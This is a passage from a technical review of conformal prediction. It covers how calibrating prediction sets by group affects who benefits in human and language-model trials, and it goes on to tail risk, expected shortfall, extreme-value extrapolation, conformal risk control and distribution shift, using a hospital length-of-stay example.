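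| Speech | Pooled | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Speech | By group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Speech | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, calibrating by group reduced the coverage gap, enlarged the size gap and raised the ratio. The odds ratios for each group show who gained and who lost:

| Task and group | Pooled | By group | Average-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: younger | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
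| Images: middle | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Images: older | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Images: unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Speech: women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Speech: men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

With equal-coverage sets, the odds ratio for images of older people fell below 1, meaning participants did worse than with no help. In the biographies, pooled sets helped more with men's cases and equal-coverage sets helped more with women's, for which the odds ratio rose a great deal.

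### How strong the evidence is

Many of the individual odds ratios are not statistically significant. In the image task, only two of the twelve are significant at the 5 percent level, and neither of the two odds ratios of 0.91 is. Only 91 of the 1,400 test images showed older people, so each participant saw about three of these images, and the participants in each arm gave about 160 answers on them in total.

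Cresswell and colleagues present the ratio of odds ratios as a descriptive statistic, but a rough calculation suggests how much it could vary by chance. Suppose that 70 percent of answers are correct, that answers are independent, and that each of two groups has 1,250 answers per arm, roughly as in the biography and speech tasks. Even if both groups benefited equally, the ratio would exceed 1.27 about 5 percent of the time. The ratio of 1.12 is well below that limit, while 1.28 and 1.33 are just above it. For younger against older people in the images, the limit is about 1.7, so chance could explain the ratio of 1.51.

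The researchers reply that three separate datasets gave the same result. But if equalizing coverage made no difference, the ratio would still rise in all three tasks by chance one time in eight. The switch in the biographies is harder to explain by chance, because women's odds ratio divided by men's went from 0.90 with pooled sets to 1.33 with equal-coverage sets. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that equalizing coverage changes who benefits, and weaker evidence that it usually makes the benefits less equal.

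Equal gains in accuracy can also have different odds ratios. A 10-point gain has an odds ratio of 1.5 if accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent, and 2.25 if it rises from 80 to 90 percent. This matters most for the images, where some groups were much easier than others. The researchers also compared the plain gains in accuracy, and equal-coverage sets again did worse.

### Whether equal set size would be fairer

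Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups prediction sets of equal average size, or giving them single-label sets equally often. For each of the nine combinations of task and set type, they compared the groups that gained most and least. The difference in gain tended to be larger when the difference in set size was larger, but it had no clear relation to the difference in coverage. In the speech task with pooled sets, for example, coverage differed by about 4 percentage points, but the gains were the same. A plausible reason for the link with set size is that larger sets give people more wrong labels to choose from, which fits an earlier trial in which larger sets lowered accuracy.

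Some of the paper's results fit poorly with the recommendation. In the biography task, the average-k sets were almost exactly equal in size across groups, with a gap of 0.01 labels, but their ratio of 1.34 was as high as that of the equal-coverage sets. In the image task, the average-k sets had a larger size gap than the pooled sets but a lower ratio. The image result supports the recommendation only if one compares the set sizes of the groups that gained most and least, and those groups are known only after the experiment.

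None of the arms was designed to equalize set size, so the recommendation rests on a correlation across nine results from three tasks. Set size also reflects how hard a case is for the model, and that difficulty may affect people's accuracy in other ways. A direct test would show different people the same cases with larger or smaller sets.

A designer can also equalize set sizes by enlarging the easier group's sets. If the hospital gave everyone a threshold of 9 days, all intervals would be 18 days wide, and patients in A would lose their narrower intervals without any benefit to patients in B. Equalizing how often each group gets a single-label set may mean showing the harder group one label even when there is good reason to doubt it.

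### Language models in place of people

Trials with people are expensive, so *Beyond Procedure*, which shares two authors with the trial, replaced the participants with language models. Each model received a case, a prediction set and usually a statement of how likely the set was to contain the correct label, and picked a label. The paper repeated the three earlier tasks and added a fourth, in which the model guessed which of ten income brackets a person was in, with race as the protected attribute. The 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82, compared with about £1,500 in payments for the human trial.

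Each figure below is a ratio of odds ratios minus one, expressed as a percentage, so zero means equal benefit. Label-clustered sets use separate thresholds for different kinds of labels.

| Task | People: pooled | People: by group | Model: pooled | Model: by group | Model: label-clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 26 | 51 | 9 | 38 | 14 |
| Biographies | 12 | 33 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Speech | 1 | 28 | 11 | 79 | 12 |
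| Income | – | – | 19 | 18 | 7 |

Pooled and equal-coverage sets ranked in the same order for language models as for people in all three shared tasks, but the sizes of the effects differ greatly. In the biographies task, equalizing coverage added 21 points for people and about 1 for the model. In the speech task, it added 27 points for people and 68 for the model.

Even the agreement about the order is less convincing than it looks. The first analysis of the biographies used the regression from the human trial and gave the opposite order, 27 for pooled sets and 10 for equal-coverage sets. The researchers then added a term for how often the model picked a label from the set, and the order matched the human one. They argue that the comparison has to allow for language models following the sets more closely than people do. But how often a model follows a set is partly an effect of the set, and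 a correction chosen because it reproduces a known result is not strong evidence that the method works.

The speech task shows how a language model can exaggerate the importance of set size. Without help, the model named the right emotion 21 percent of the time, not far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among eight. It was wrong whenever it ignored the set. Its accuracy therefore depended heavily on the set, and a smaller set made a correct answer much more likely. It was right for 45 percent of women's recordings and 44 percent of men's with pooled sets, compared with 51 and 39 percent with equal coverage. People can hear whether a speaker is angry, so they depend less on the size of the set.

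The figures also depend on the model. In the biography task, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.2-3B raised them from 7, 8 and 2 percent to 50, 66 and 36 percent, though their order stayed the same. Random variation also inflates the measure, because the measure always compares the extreme groups and cannot fall below zero. In the image task, the figure for pooled sets was 9 percent in the original analysis but averaged 23 percent over 1,000 random resamples of the answers.

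The income task was an exception to the general pattern. Equal-coverage sets scored slightly better than pooled sets, but they did so because they gave the model almost no help. They contained 7.2 of the ten brackets on average, compared with 5.4 for pooled sets. The model's accuracy was 14.9 percent with equal-coverage sets, 20.4 percent with pooled sets and 14.7 percent without help. Separate calibration also did not reduce the coverage gap in this test sample, so the result is weak evidence for equal coverage.

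The same task gives more evidence against relying on set size alone. A method that limits the number of labels in each set reduced the size gap to 0.01 labels, but its score of 20 percent was no better than that of pooled sets, which had a gap of 0.26. Still, across the five methods compared, smaller size gaps tended to go with more equal benefits in every task. With only five methods per task, this is a reason to check set sizes but not to treat equal sizes as proof of fairness.

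### Label-clustered calibration

*Beyond Procedure* recommends a four-step method based on labels rather than protected groups. Some occupations are easy to recognize and others are easily confused, so a single threshold works poorly for both.

1. Set aside 30 percent of the calibration data. For each label, record how the model's errors are distributed among cases with that true label.
2. Sort the labels into K clusters with similar errors. Labels with too few cases share the pooled threshold.
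3. On the remaining calibration data, compute a separate threshold for each cluster.
4. For a new case, include each candidate label if its error is no larger than the threshold for that label's cluster.

The same thresholds apply to every protected group. The method guarantees 90 percent coverage among cases whose true label is in a given cluster.

The authors also prove a limit on the difference in average set size between groups a and b. Write r(y, a) for the average set size in group a among cases with true label y. Then

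size gap ≤ E + M + |Σ_y P(Y = y | A = b) · (r(y, a) − r(y, b))|.

E is the largest difference in r(y, a) between two labels in the same cluster. M is the difference between the largest and smallest average set sizes across clusters in group a. The final term compares members of the two groups who have the same true label.

With one cluster, the method is ordinary pooled calibration and M is zero, but E can be large because easy and hard labels share a cluster. Giving each label its own cluster makes E zero, but rare labels get unstable thresholds and M can be large. A small number of clusters may keep both low. In the biography and speech tasks, two clusters gave the smallest size gap.

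The theorem provides limited support because it gives only an upper limit on the gap, and a method with a smaller upper limit can still have a larger gap. Separate thresholds for protected groups can increase the limit's final term, but pooled calibration avoids that problem too. In the experiments, label clustering had a lower ratio than pooled calibration for biographies and income but a higher one for images and speech.

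Label clustering also does not guarantee the equal coverage across groups that Romano and colleagues wanted. In the image task, coverage with label-clustered sets ranged from 87 percent for middle-aged people to 95 percent for younger people. The method needs labels to sort, so a version for numerical outcomes could group them into bands, such as short and long stays, but these experiments do not test one.

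### What defenders of equal coverage can reply

Romano and colleagues required equal coverage and accepted unequal widths because the widths show how uncertain the model's predictions are. A defender can add that equal widths may hide this uncertainty. With the pooled threshold of 5 days, the screen shows "5 to 15 days, 90 percent" for patients in either group with a 10-day forecast. Intervals with this threshold missed 5 percent of the calibration stays in A and 26 percent in B, so the 90 percent label is wrong for B even though the display looks fair.

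The image task has the same problem. The pooled sets that *Beyond Procedure* recreated left out the true label for 15 percent of older people and 5 percent of younger people. Counting correct answers treats such an omission like any other mistake. In medicine, a list that leaves out the true diagnosis can do more harm than a long list, because a doctor may stop considering diagnoses that aren't listed. Equal coverage is therefore easier to defend in medicine than in a guessing task where all errors are equally bad.

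Equal widths do not have to be misleading if the stated percentages reflect how much the hospital knows about each group. The hospital could show the manager "5 to 15 days, 95 percent" for a patient in A and "5 to 15 days, 74 percent" for one in B, although it would need more than 19 cases to estimate B's figure well. Printing the same width and the same percentage for both groups would be wrong for at least one of them.

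The reply works best if the purpose of the intervals is to report the model's uncertainty honestly. But they are also meant to help decision makers, and a correct interval fails at that if it leads to worse decisions about older people. Neither standard improves the model's predictions for the group that is harder to predict. With the same model, that group gets either intervals that miss the true value more often or wider, less informative ones, and the choice depends on which does more harm in the decision at hand.

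### How the makeup of a group can reverse a size gap

Even a plain comparison of average sizes can mislead. Suppose the hospital predicts where patients will go after discharge, and the prediction sets have these average sizes:

| Ward | Average size in A | Average size in B | Share of A's patients | Share of B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned surgery | 1.4 | 1.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Emergency | 3.0 | 2.8 | 20% | 80% |
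| All patients | 1.72 | 2.48 | 100% | 100% |

Group A's prediction sets are larger than group B's in both wards but smaller overall, because most of A's patients are in the ward where discharge is easy to predict. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. To equalize the overall averages, a hospital would have to enlarge A's sets or shrink B's, which would widen the gap within at least one ward.

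Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the overall gap into two parts. If s(a, z) is the average set size in group a and ward z, and π(a, z) is the share of group a in that ward, the gap between groups a and b is

Σ_z π(a, z) · [s(a, z) − s(b, z)] + Σ_z [π(a, z) − π(b, z)] · s(b, z).

The first sum, +0.20 labels, is the average gap within wards. The second, −0.96, is the effect of having different shares in each ward. They add up to the overall gap of −0.76.

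Comparing cases that look similar to the model can show how much the makeup of the groups matters. Each case is weighted by the estimated probability that a case with similar model outputs belongs to the other group. The prediction sets stay the same, and only the averages change. A reversal occurs when the overall gap and the gap within a subgroup, such as an occupation, have opposite signs. Counted across a range of coverage targets, reversals in biography data fell from 20 to 2 after reweighting. In census data on occupations from five years, reweighting cut the total from 930 to 614 and the number of strong conflicts from 400 to 1.

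Reweighting helps explain a gap but does not remove it. Caseworkers still face the real mix of cases, so a group whose cases are mostly hard still gets longer lists. The weighted comparison also provides little information about people with no close counterparts in the other group.

### Tilted Mondrian: gains and costs

Gao and colleagues also propose a way to reduce gaps within subgroups while keeping equal coverage for the protected groups. Suppose sets have 90 percent coverage for both women and men but cover female surgeons less often than male surgeons. Their method, Tilted Mondrian, adjusts the errors before calibration:

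1. On a separate part of the data, measure coverage for women and men in each occupation.
2. In each occupation, raise the error scores of the better-covered group, which makes its labels harder to include, and lower those of the other group.
3. Reset the thresholds so that overall coverage for women and for men stays the same. Reject any adjustment that costs a better-covered subgroup more than 1 point of coverage, lowers coverage in a worse-covered subgroup or widens the gap in any occupation.
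4. Among the remaining adjustments, choose the one with the smallest worst gap, fix it, and calibrate women and men separately on fresh data.

The rank argument still applies because the adjustment is fixed before calibration. The guarantee holds for women and for men as groups, but not for each occupation.

The main results use one minus the model's probability for a label as the error. The gaps are in percentage points of coverage.

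| Data | Subgroups | Worst gap before | Worst gap after | Change in average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, women and men | Occupation | 16.1 | 9.0 | +0.012 labels |
| Census occupations, women and men | Education | 3.7 | 1.4 | +0.007 labels |
| Census incomes, Black and white people | Education | 3.3 | 2.4 | +0.001 labels |
| Time-use diaries, women and men | Employment status | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.000 labels |

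The biographies show a large gain with little increase in set size, but the result depends on the measure of error. With another measure, the worst gap in the biographies stayed at 3.6 points while the average set grew by 0.34 labels. In the time-use data, the gap grew from 0.7 to 3.6 points with a different measure. The checks in step 3 apply only to the data used to choose the adjustment, so a gap can grow in new data.

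A version aimed at set size reduced the largest gap in set size from 0.18 to 0.14 labels in the census occupations and barely changed it in the biographies, from 0.065 to 0.063. These experiments measured coverage and size but not people's decisions, so it is unknown whether the smaller gaps would benefit people more equally.

Part of the improvement comes from lowering coverage for people who were better covered. If overall coverage for women must stay the same, raising it for female surgeons means lowering it for women in other occupations. Gao and colleagues prove a limit on how much any method with these rules can shrink the gap. Suppose female surgeons are 5 percent of women, and 60 percent of women work in occupations where women are better covered than men. If no better-covered subgroup may lose more than 1 percentage point of coverage, the gap between male and female surgeons can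 shrink by at most 1 × (1 + 60/5) = 13 points, and never by more than its original size.

The method also uses data that could otherwise go into calibration. In the biography experiment, choosing the adjustment took half of the data held back for calibration. That made little difference with 79,390 cases in each half, but a hospital with 19 past patients in B would have too few to split. The current version compares only two protected groups at a time.

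### What a test with numerical intervals would have to measure

All the experiments in this section used labels, so their results may not carry over to numerical intervals. A set of seven occupations does not show which one is most likely unless the display ranks them. A manager who sees an interval of 1 to 19 days around a forecast of 10 still has the forecast, so extra width may do less harm than extra labels. It could also do more harm if it makes the manager distrust a forecast that is good enough for the decision.

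A useful trial would show managers the same patients and forecasts in several versions: the forecast alone, intervals of equal width, intervals with equal coverage, and the calibrated probability of a stay longer than 12 days. Each interval should be labeled with its true coverage for the patient's group, so that the effect of a false label is not mistaken for an effect of width. The trial should also show some patients with both a wide interval and a narrower one, each labeled with its own coverage, such as 95 and 80 percent. That would separate the effect of width from the difficulty of the case, which the label experiments could not do.

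The main outcome should be the expected loss in each group, not the number of correct decisions. The trial should report how much each display reduces the loss in A and B and how large a difference remains between the groups. It should also report separately the losses from intervals that miss the true value, since equal-width intervals would probably miss more often in B.

Trials also need to plan their group sizes. If 70 percent of answers are correct, a trial needs about 4,500 independent answers per group in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ratio of odds ratios of 1.2. The biography and speech tasks had about 1,250. Drawing patients in their natural proportions would repeat the image task's problem with older people, so trials should include extra cases from the smaller group.

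If the trial measured only losses, it could still miss one effect of unequal widths. A manager who keeps seeing wide intervals for patients in B may start reserving beds for all of them, even those the forecast shows to be safe. The trial should therefore also record how often managers reserve a bed for patients in A and B who have the same calibrated chance of a long stay.

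## How large the misses are: risk beyond the ends of the interval

Coverage counts one miss whether a patient stays one day or three months past the upper end of the interval. This limitation remains even when new cases are exchangeable with the calibration data, as they are in all the examples below.

Suppose the intervals in the running example miss exactly 10 percent of patients in each group, and every missed patient stays longer than the upper end of their interval.

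| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for a forecast of 10 days | 6 to 14 days | 1 to 19 days |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average overrun among misses | 2 days | 30 days |
| Average overrun per patient | 0.2 days | 3 days |

The last row is the miss rate multiplied by the average overrun among misses. If the manager promises each bed for the day the interval ends and pays another hospital €1,000 for every day of overrun, the misses cost €200 per patient in A and €3,000 per patient in B. The intervals have equal coverage, and B's is correctly wider to reflect its greater uncertainty, but it is only a little over twice as wide as A's, while B's overruns are 15 times as long. A manager who follows the worst-case rule and considers only outcomes inside the interval would ignore these costs.

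### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have the same problem when they summarize possible losses in one number. Let L be a loss, such as the number of days by which a stay exceeds its forecast. The value at risk at level β is a quantile:

VaR_β(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ β.

Expected shortfall averages all the quantiles from that level upward:

ES_β(L) = 1/(1 − β) · ∫ VaR_p(L) dp, with p running from β to 1.

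If L has a continuous distribution, this is the average loss among the worst 1 − β of cases. *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* (2013) notes that it is also called "conditional value at risk" and "expected tail loss". The difference between the two measures is the "mean excess loss".

In the example, the value at risk at the 90 percent level is the number of days the hospital adds to each forecast, 4 in A and 9 in B. The expected shortfall is 4 + 2 = 6 days in A and 9 + 30 = 39 days in B. If every overrun in B doubled, the intervals, their coverage and the value at risk would stay the same, but B's expected shortfall would rise to 69 days.

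In 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed replacing value at risk with expected shortfall because value at risk does not capture tail risk, the chance and size of rare, costly outcomes. Its 2016 standard for trading losses replaced value at risk at 99 percent with expected shortfall at 97.5 percent. The two are almost identical for losses that follow a bell curve, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the average, but they differ when losses are rare and large. For example, a position that loses €100 million with a probability of 0.8 percent, and otherwise nothing, has a 99 percent value at risk of zero and a 97.5 percent expected shortfall of €32 million.

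### Which end the misses fall beyond

The 90 percent guarantee limits the total share of misses, but not how they are split between the two sides of the interval. An interval that extends equally far on both sides of the forecast can therefore have all its misses on one side. This is likely for lengths of stay, which can run much further over a forecast than under it.

Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, give each end its own limit:

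P(Y > upper end) ≤ α⁺ and P(Y < lower end) ≤ α⁻, where α⁺ + α⁻ = α.

To do this, the hospital keeps the sign of each error. For the upper end in A, with α⁺ = 0.05, it sorts the 99 values of "actual minus forecast" and takes the 95th smallest. For the lower end, it does the same with "forecast minus actual". The rank argument applies to each end separately.

Cuonzo and Deliu tested this in simulations of 3,000 observations, repeated 500 times, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Their skewed data had a long lower tail, as investment returns often do.

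| Data | Calibration | Below the lower end | Above the upper end | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Standard | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.34 |
| Bell curve | Separate ends | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.35 |
| Skewed | Standard | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.29 |
| Skewed | Separate ends | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.63 |

Separate calibration had almost no downside with symmetric data. With skewed data, it halved the misses on the dangerous side but made the intervals 15 percent wider. In forecasts of the daily returns of three investment funds, standard intervals missed large losses more often than intended, and separate calibration came closest to the target.

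Cuonzo and Deliu describe a possible loss of efficiency, because they prove only that such a 90 percent interval has overall coverage of at most about 95 percent. A tighter limit holds as long as the ends of the interval do not cross. A stay then cannot be both too short and too long for the interval, so the overall miss rate is the sum of the two miss rates. Under the paper's own assumptions, overall coverage therefore exceeds the target by at most 2/(n + 1), or 2 percentage points with 99 cases.

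The limits on misses above and below the interval need not be equal. A manager who fears overruns could allow 1 percent of outcomes to fall above the interval and 9 percent below it. A manager who only needs to know when a bed will be free could drop the lower end and allow the full 10 percent to fall above the upper end.

Designers who want narrow intervals have an incentive to do the opposite. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, studies how the division of misses affects width. Let c be the share of permitted misses that the designer assigns to the upper end. If extreme outcomes have heavy tails and α is small, the width is roughly proportional to

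c^(−ξ) + γ(1 − c)^(−ξ),

where ξ measures how heavy the tails are and γ is the size of the lower tail relative to the upper one. If only the upper tail is heavy, γ is zero and the shortest interval puts nearly all the misses above the upper end. An interval that splits them equally is 2^ξ times as long, which is twice as long for ξ = 1.

Wang compared the two choices on 24,944 French motor-insurance policies with claims and on 72,685 American wildfires, with a target of 95 percent.

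| Data | Division of misses | Below | Above | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Equal | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| Insurance claims | Chosen for width | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.61 |
| Wildfire size | Equal | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.00 |
| Wildfire size | Chosen for width | 0.0% | 4.6% | 0.42 |

Both versions met the coverage target, but the narrower wildfire intervals more than doubled the share of fires that grew larger than the upper end. The median fire in these data burned 0.35 acres, and one in a thousand burned more than about 23,000 acres, so a miss above the upper end can be a disaster. Wang treats the division of misses between the two ends as open to choice only when nobody has set a separate limit for each, and a fire service would have good reason to set them.

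How misses are divided between the two ends of the interval also matters for fairness. If one group has a heavy upper tail and another a heavy lower tail, Wang proves that any common division leaves at least one group with an interval 2^ξ times as long as its shortest possible interval. A designer could avoid this by choosing a separate division for each group, but then two groups with equal coverage could have very different rates of harmful misses. For example, 5 percent of group A's patients and 10 percent of group B's might stay longer than the upper end of their intervals.

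A hospital can prevent this by calibrating the upper end separately in each group. With α⁺ = 0.05, B's 19 cases are just enough, and B's upper end uses the largest of their signed errors. The hospital could then expect at most 5 percent of patients in either group to stay longer than the upper end of their interval, although the overruns could still be much longer in B.

### How high the coverage can go

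A manager who worries about long overruns can get 99 percent coverage only with enough calibration cases. A finite interval needs at least (1 − α)/α of them, which is 99 for 99 percent coverage and 999 for 99.9 percent. An interval that limits misses at each end separately needs enough cases for the stricter limit. Group B has only 19 cases, so it cannot have a finite 99 percent interval. Pooling the 118 cases from both groups would produce one, but with no coverage guarantee for group B.

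Group A's 99 cases are just enough for a 99 percent interval. The interval would use the largest of the 99 errors, so one patient would determine its width for everyone in the group. If the cases are independent, there is a 14 percent chance that the intervals will miss more than twice as often as intended.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest error

Planning flood defenses and bank reserves often requires prediction intervals with much higher coverage than the calibration data can support. Pasche and colleagues propose extreme conformal prediction, a four-step method that estimates errors larger than any in the data.

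1. Choose a high threshold u, such as the 95th percentile of the calibration errors.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the errors above u. This is a family of curves for the tail of a distribution, with the form

   P(S > y | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

   where S is the error, σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail fades. At ξ = 0 the tail is exponential.
3. Use the curve to find the error that only a share α of cases should exceed. If a share p of cases lies above u, this error is u + (σ/ξ)[(p/α)^ξ − 1].
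4. Allow for uncertainty in the fit by using the upper end of a confidence interval for a high percentile. For 99 percent coverage, this could be a 99.5 percent confidence interval for the 99.5th percentile, since 0.995 × 0.995 is just above 0.99.

The method still needs exchangeability, or weights that correct for its absence. It is also no longer distribution-free, because it assumes that errors above the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Theory supports this assumption for a wide range of distributions as the threshold rises, but a hospital has a finite sample and a fixed threshold. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can give finite-sample guarantees beyond the range of the data without extra assumptions.

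Group B shows how much the assumption can matter. Take a threshold of 9 days, which 10 percent of errors exceed, by 30 days on average. Two tails with that same average give these results before any allowance for uncertainty:

| Tail | Days to add for 99% | Days to add for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ξ = 0, σ = 30) | 78 | 147 |
| Heavier (ξ = 0.5, σ = 15) | 74 | 279 |

The two tails require nearly the same number of days at 99 percent, but at 99.9 percent one requires almost twice as many as the other. The hospital could not choose between them with 19 cases, only one of which is above the threshold. Pasche and colleagues used at least 1,000 calibration cases in their simulations, with 50 or more above the threshold. Extrapolation without the confidence interval often had too little coverage in small samples. The cautious version, which uses the confidence interval, nearly always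 had enough, but with 1,000 cases and the most extreme target, its calculation had numerical problems in up to 85 percent of runs. Changing the threshold slightly often fixed them.

### The flood-forecasting test

Pasche and colleagues also tested the method on the river Aare, which has caused several major floods in Bern. Each day they forecast an upper limit for the next day's average flow, using ten days of data on rainfall at six places and flow at an upstream station. They trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, used the next ten years for calibration and tested the limits on the following 38 years. Because the river runs higher in late spring and summer, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same season as the forecast. They left out the years after 1999 because the data had changed too much.

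With a perfectly accurate method, the river would exceed the limit on about 2,776 days of the test period at 80 percent coverage and on 1.4 days at 99.99 percent. The models' own limits were too low in most cases. Ordinary conformal calibration worked at the two lowest coverage levels, gave worse coverage than the uncorrected forecasts at the next few, and produced infinite limits at the two highest. Extreme conformal prediction gave finite limits at every level and met the coverage target with every model.

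The corrected limits were also narrow enough to be informative. At 99.9 percent they were not much higher than the ordinary ones, and in some seasons they were lower. On July 25, 1973, the river exceeded the best-fitting model's own 99.99 percent limit but stayed within the corrected one.

Even 38 years is a short test of the highest level, 99.99 percent. A method that missed twice as often as it should would have about a 23 percent chance of at most one miss in that time. The evidence is stronger at 99 or 99.9 percent, where more misses were expected. A 99.99 percent limit is also still a value at risk, so it does not show how far the river might rise above it.

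### Limiting the average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss rate with a loss that can depend on the size of the miss. Suppose the hospital adds λ days to each forecast, and the loss is the number of days by which the patient outstays that limit. The hospital chooses a target r for the average loss and picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ r.

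Here L₁ to Lₙ are the losses of the calibration patients, and B is the largest possible loss. The new patient's expected loss is then at most r.

The proof resembles the rank argument. If the hospital knew the new patient's loss, it could choose λ so that the average loss over all n + 1 patients was at most r. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of them, so the new patient's expected loss would also be at most r. Since the hospital doesn't know this loss, it uses B instead. This never lowers λ, and a higher λ never increases a patient's loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

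Suppose an insurer pays for every day of an overrun after the 60th, so the hospital's own loss is at most 60 days. The term B/(n + 1) is then 60/100 = 0.6 days in A and 60/20 = 3 days in B. With the current limit of 4 days above the forecast, A's nine calibration misses might add up to 18 days of overrun. The hospital could then promise an average of (18 + 60)/100 = 0.78 days, about four times the true figure of 0.2. In B, it could not promise less than 3 days, even if no calibration patient exceeded the limit. It would need at least 59 calibration cases to promise 1 day and at least 299 to promise 0.2 days.

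Without a maximum loss, no such guarantee is possible. If one patient in a million stayed for a million years, the average stay would rise by a year, and the calibration data would almost certainly not include that patient. The maximum has to be a limit that no loss can exceed, and *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the largest loss in the calibration data does not suffice. A hospital could instead ignore overruns beyond 60 days, but the guarantee would then leave out the longest stays.

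The other main condition is that a more cautious choice never increases the loss. This holds for overruns but not for the manager's total cost, because a later limit leads to more empty beds as well as fewer cancelled operations. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever the target. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid procedure of this kind, but still assumes bounded losses that never rise with caution.

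With more calibration data, the method can keep the average miss close to its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to calibrate a model that marks polyps, which are growths in the gut. Their target was to miss 10 percent of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed share was 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The model's outputs were regions of an image, not numerical intervals.

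### Limiting the average of the worst cases

A limit on the average loss still allows a few very large losses if most patients have none. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether their method could also limit expected shortfall. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, showed that it can, using another formula for the same quantity:

ES_β(L) = the smallest value, over all t, of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − β).

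For any fixed t, the right-hand side is at least as large as the expected shortfall. It is also the average of a new loss that never rises as the interval widens. Conformal risk control can therefore limit this average, provided the hospital chooses t without using the calibration data.

For the worst tenth of cases, dividing by 1 − β multiplies losses by ten. With t = 0, the best choice in this example, the maximum of the new loss is 600 days, up from 60. Even if no calibration patient overran, the lowest limit the hospital could guarantee for the average overrun among the worst tenth would be 600/100 = 6 days in A and 600/20 = 30 days in B.

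In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) offer a different guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent, over the draw of the calibration data. They sort the observed losses and cautiously estimate the share of all cases that fall below each one. They treat any loss beyond the largest observed one as the maximum possible loss. The resulting curve gives simultaneous upper limits on the average loss, any quantile and expected shortfall.

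In a test on recognizing objects in photos, with losses between 0 and 1, the best limit on the average loss was 0.055, close to the actual 0.048. The best limit on expected shortfall was 0.419, about twice the actual 0.207, and an older method gave 0.971. Limits on the tail are loose because only a small part of the data informs them, so they rely on the assumed maximum loss for the rest. The test used sets of labels, but the mathematics also applies to losses from numerical intervals. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also reports that the approach of Snell and colleagues often overestimates risk, and proposes tighter limits.

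### Equal risk in every group

A hospital can set the same limit on average loss in each group by calibrating each group separately, as it does for coverage. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* proves an exact guarantee of this kind for groups that do not overlap. Snell and colleagues calculated separate limits on expected shortfall for two groups of nursery-school applicants, divided by family financial status.

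Using one threshold for everyone can leave large differences in loss between groups. *ReCIRC* (2026) reports a simulation in which some cases were much harder to predict than others. With a target of 0.10, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss of 0.234 in the worst group, which the paper's own method reduced to 0.113. In at least some of the paper's experiments, the groups are bands of model uncertainty, so the result is only indirect evidence about protected groups.

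Groups with the same limit on expected loss can still face different risks. For independent cases and losses that change smoothly with λ, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most 2B/(n + 1) below the limit. In the example, this is 1.2 days for A and 6 days for B. With a limit of 3 days, the average overrun would therefore be between 1.8 and 3 days in A, but between 0 and 3 days in B.

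Equal risk also conflicts with equal coverage. Suppose B's overruns have an exponential tail, and the hospital, without insurance, wants to reduce the average overrun from 3 days per patient to A's 0.2. It would have to add about 90 days to each forecast instead of 9. Coverage in B would rise to 99.3 percent, compared with 90 percent in A, and a patient with a 10-day forecast would get an upper limit of day 100, which would be useless for planning beds.

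The hospital could instead keep B's 90 percent interval and add that "one patient in ten stays longer than this, by 30 days on average." The manager could then arrange a backup bed without reserving the current one for three months. If the tail is exponential, estimating the 30-day average with a standard error of 5 days would take about 36 misses, and so records of about 360 patients in B. The hospital has records of 19, only one of whom stayed longer than the interval predicted.

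## When new cases differ from the calibration data

Guarantees about coverage and average loss both assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose a new infection reaches the hospital, and 5 percent of all patients now stay far beyond the upper end of their intervals. Coverage for the other 95 percent remains at 90 percent, so overall coverage falls to 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 percent, a drop that the manager could easily mistake for bad luck.

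If the infection affects only group B, which makes up about 16 percent of patients, then about 31 percent (5/16) of B's patients have it.

| | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the infection | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Infection spread evenly | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Infection only in B | 90% | 62% | 85.5% |

Overall coverage is the same in the last two rows, so a hospital that checks only overall coverage cannot tell that B has lost 28 points and A has lost none. A B patient with a 10-day forecast still gets the label "1 to 19 days, 90 percent". The hospital calculated the 9-day margin on either side from old errors, and new outcomes don't change it until somebody recalibrates.

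### How exchangeability fails

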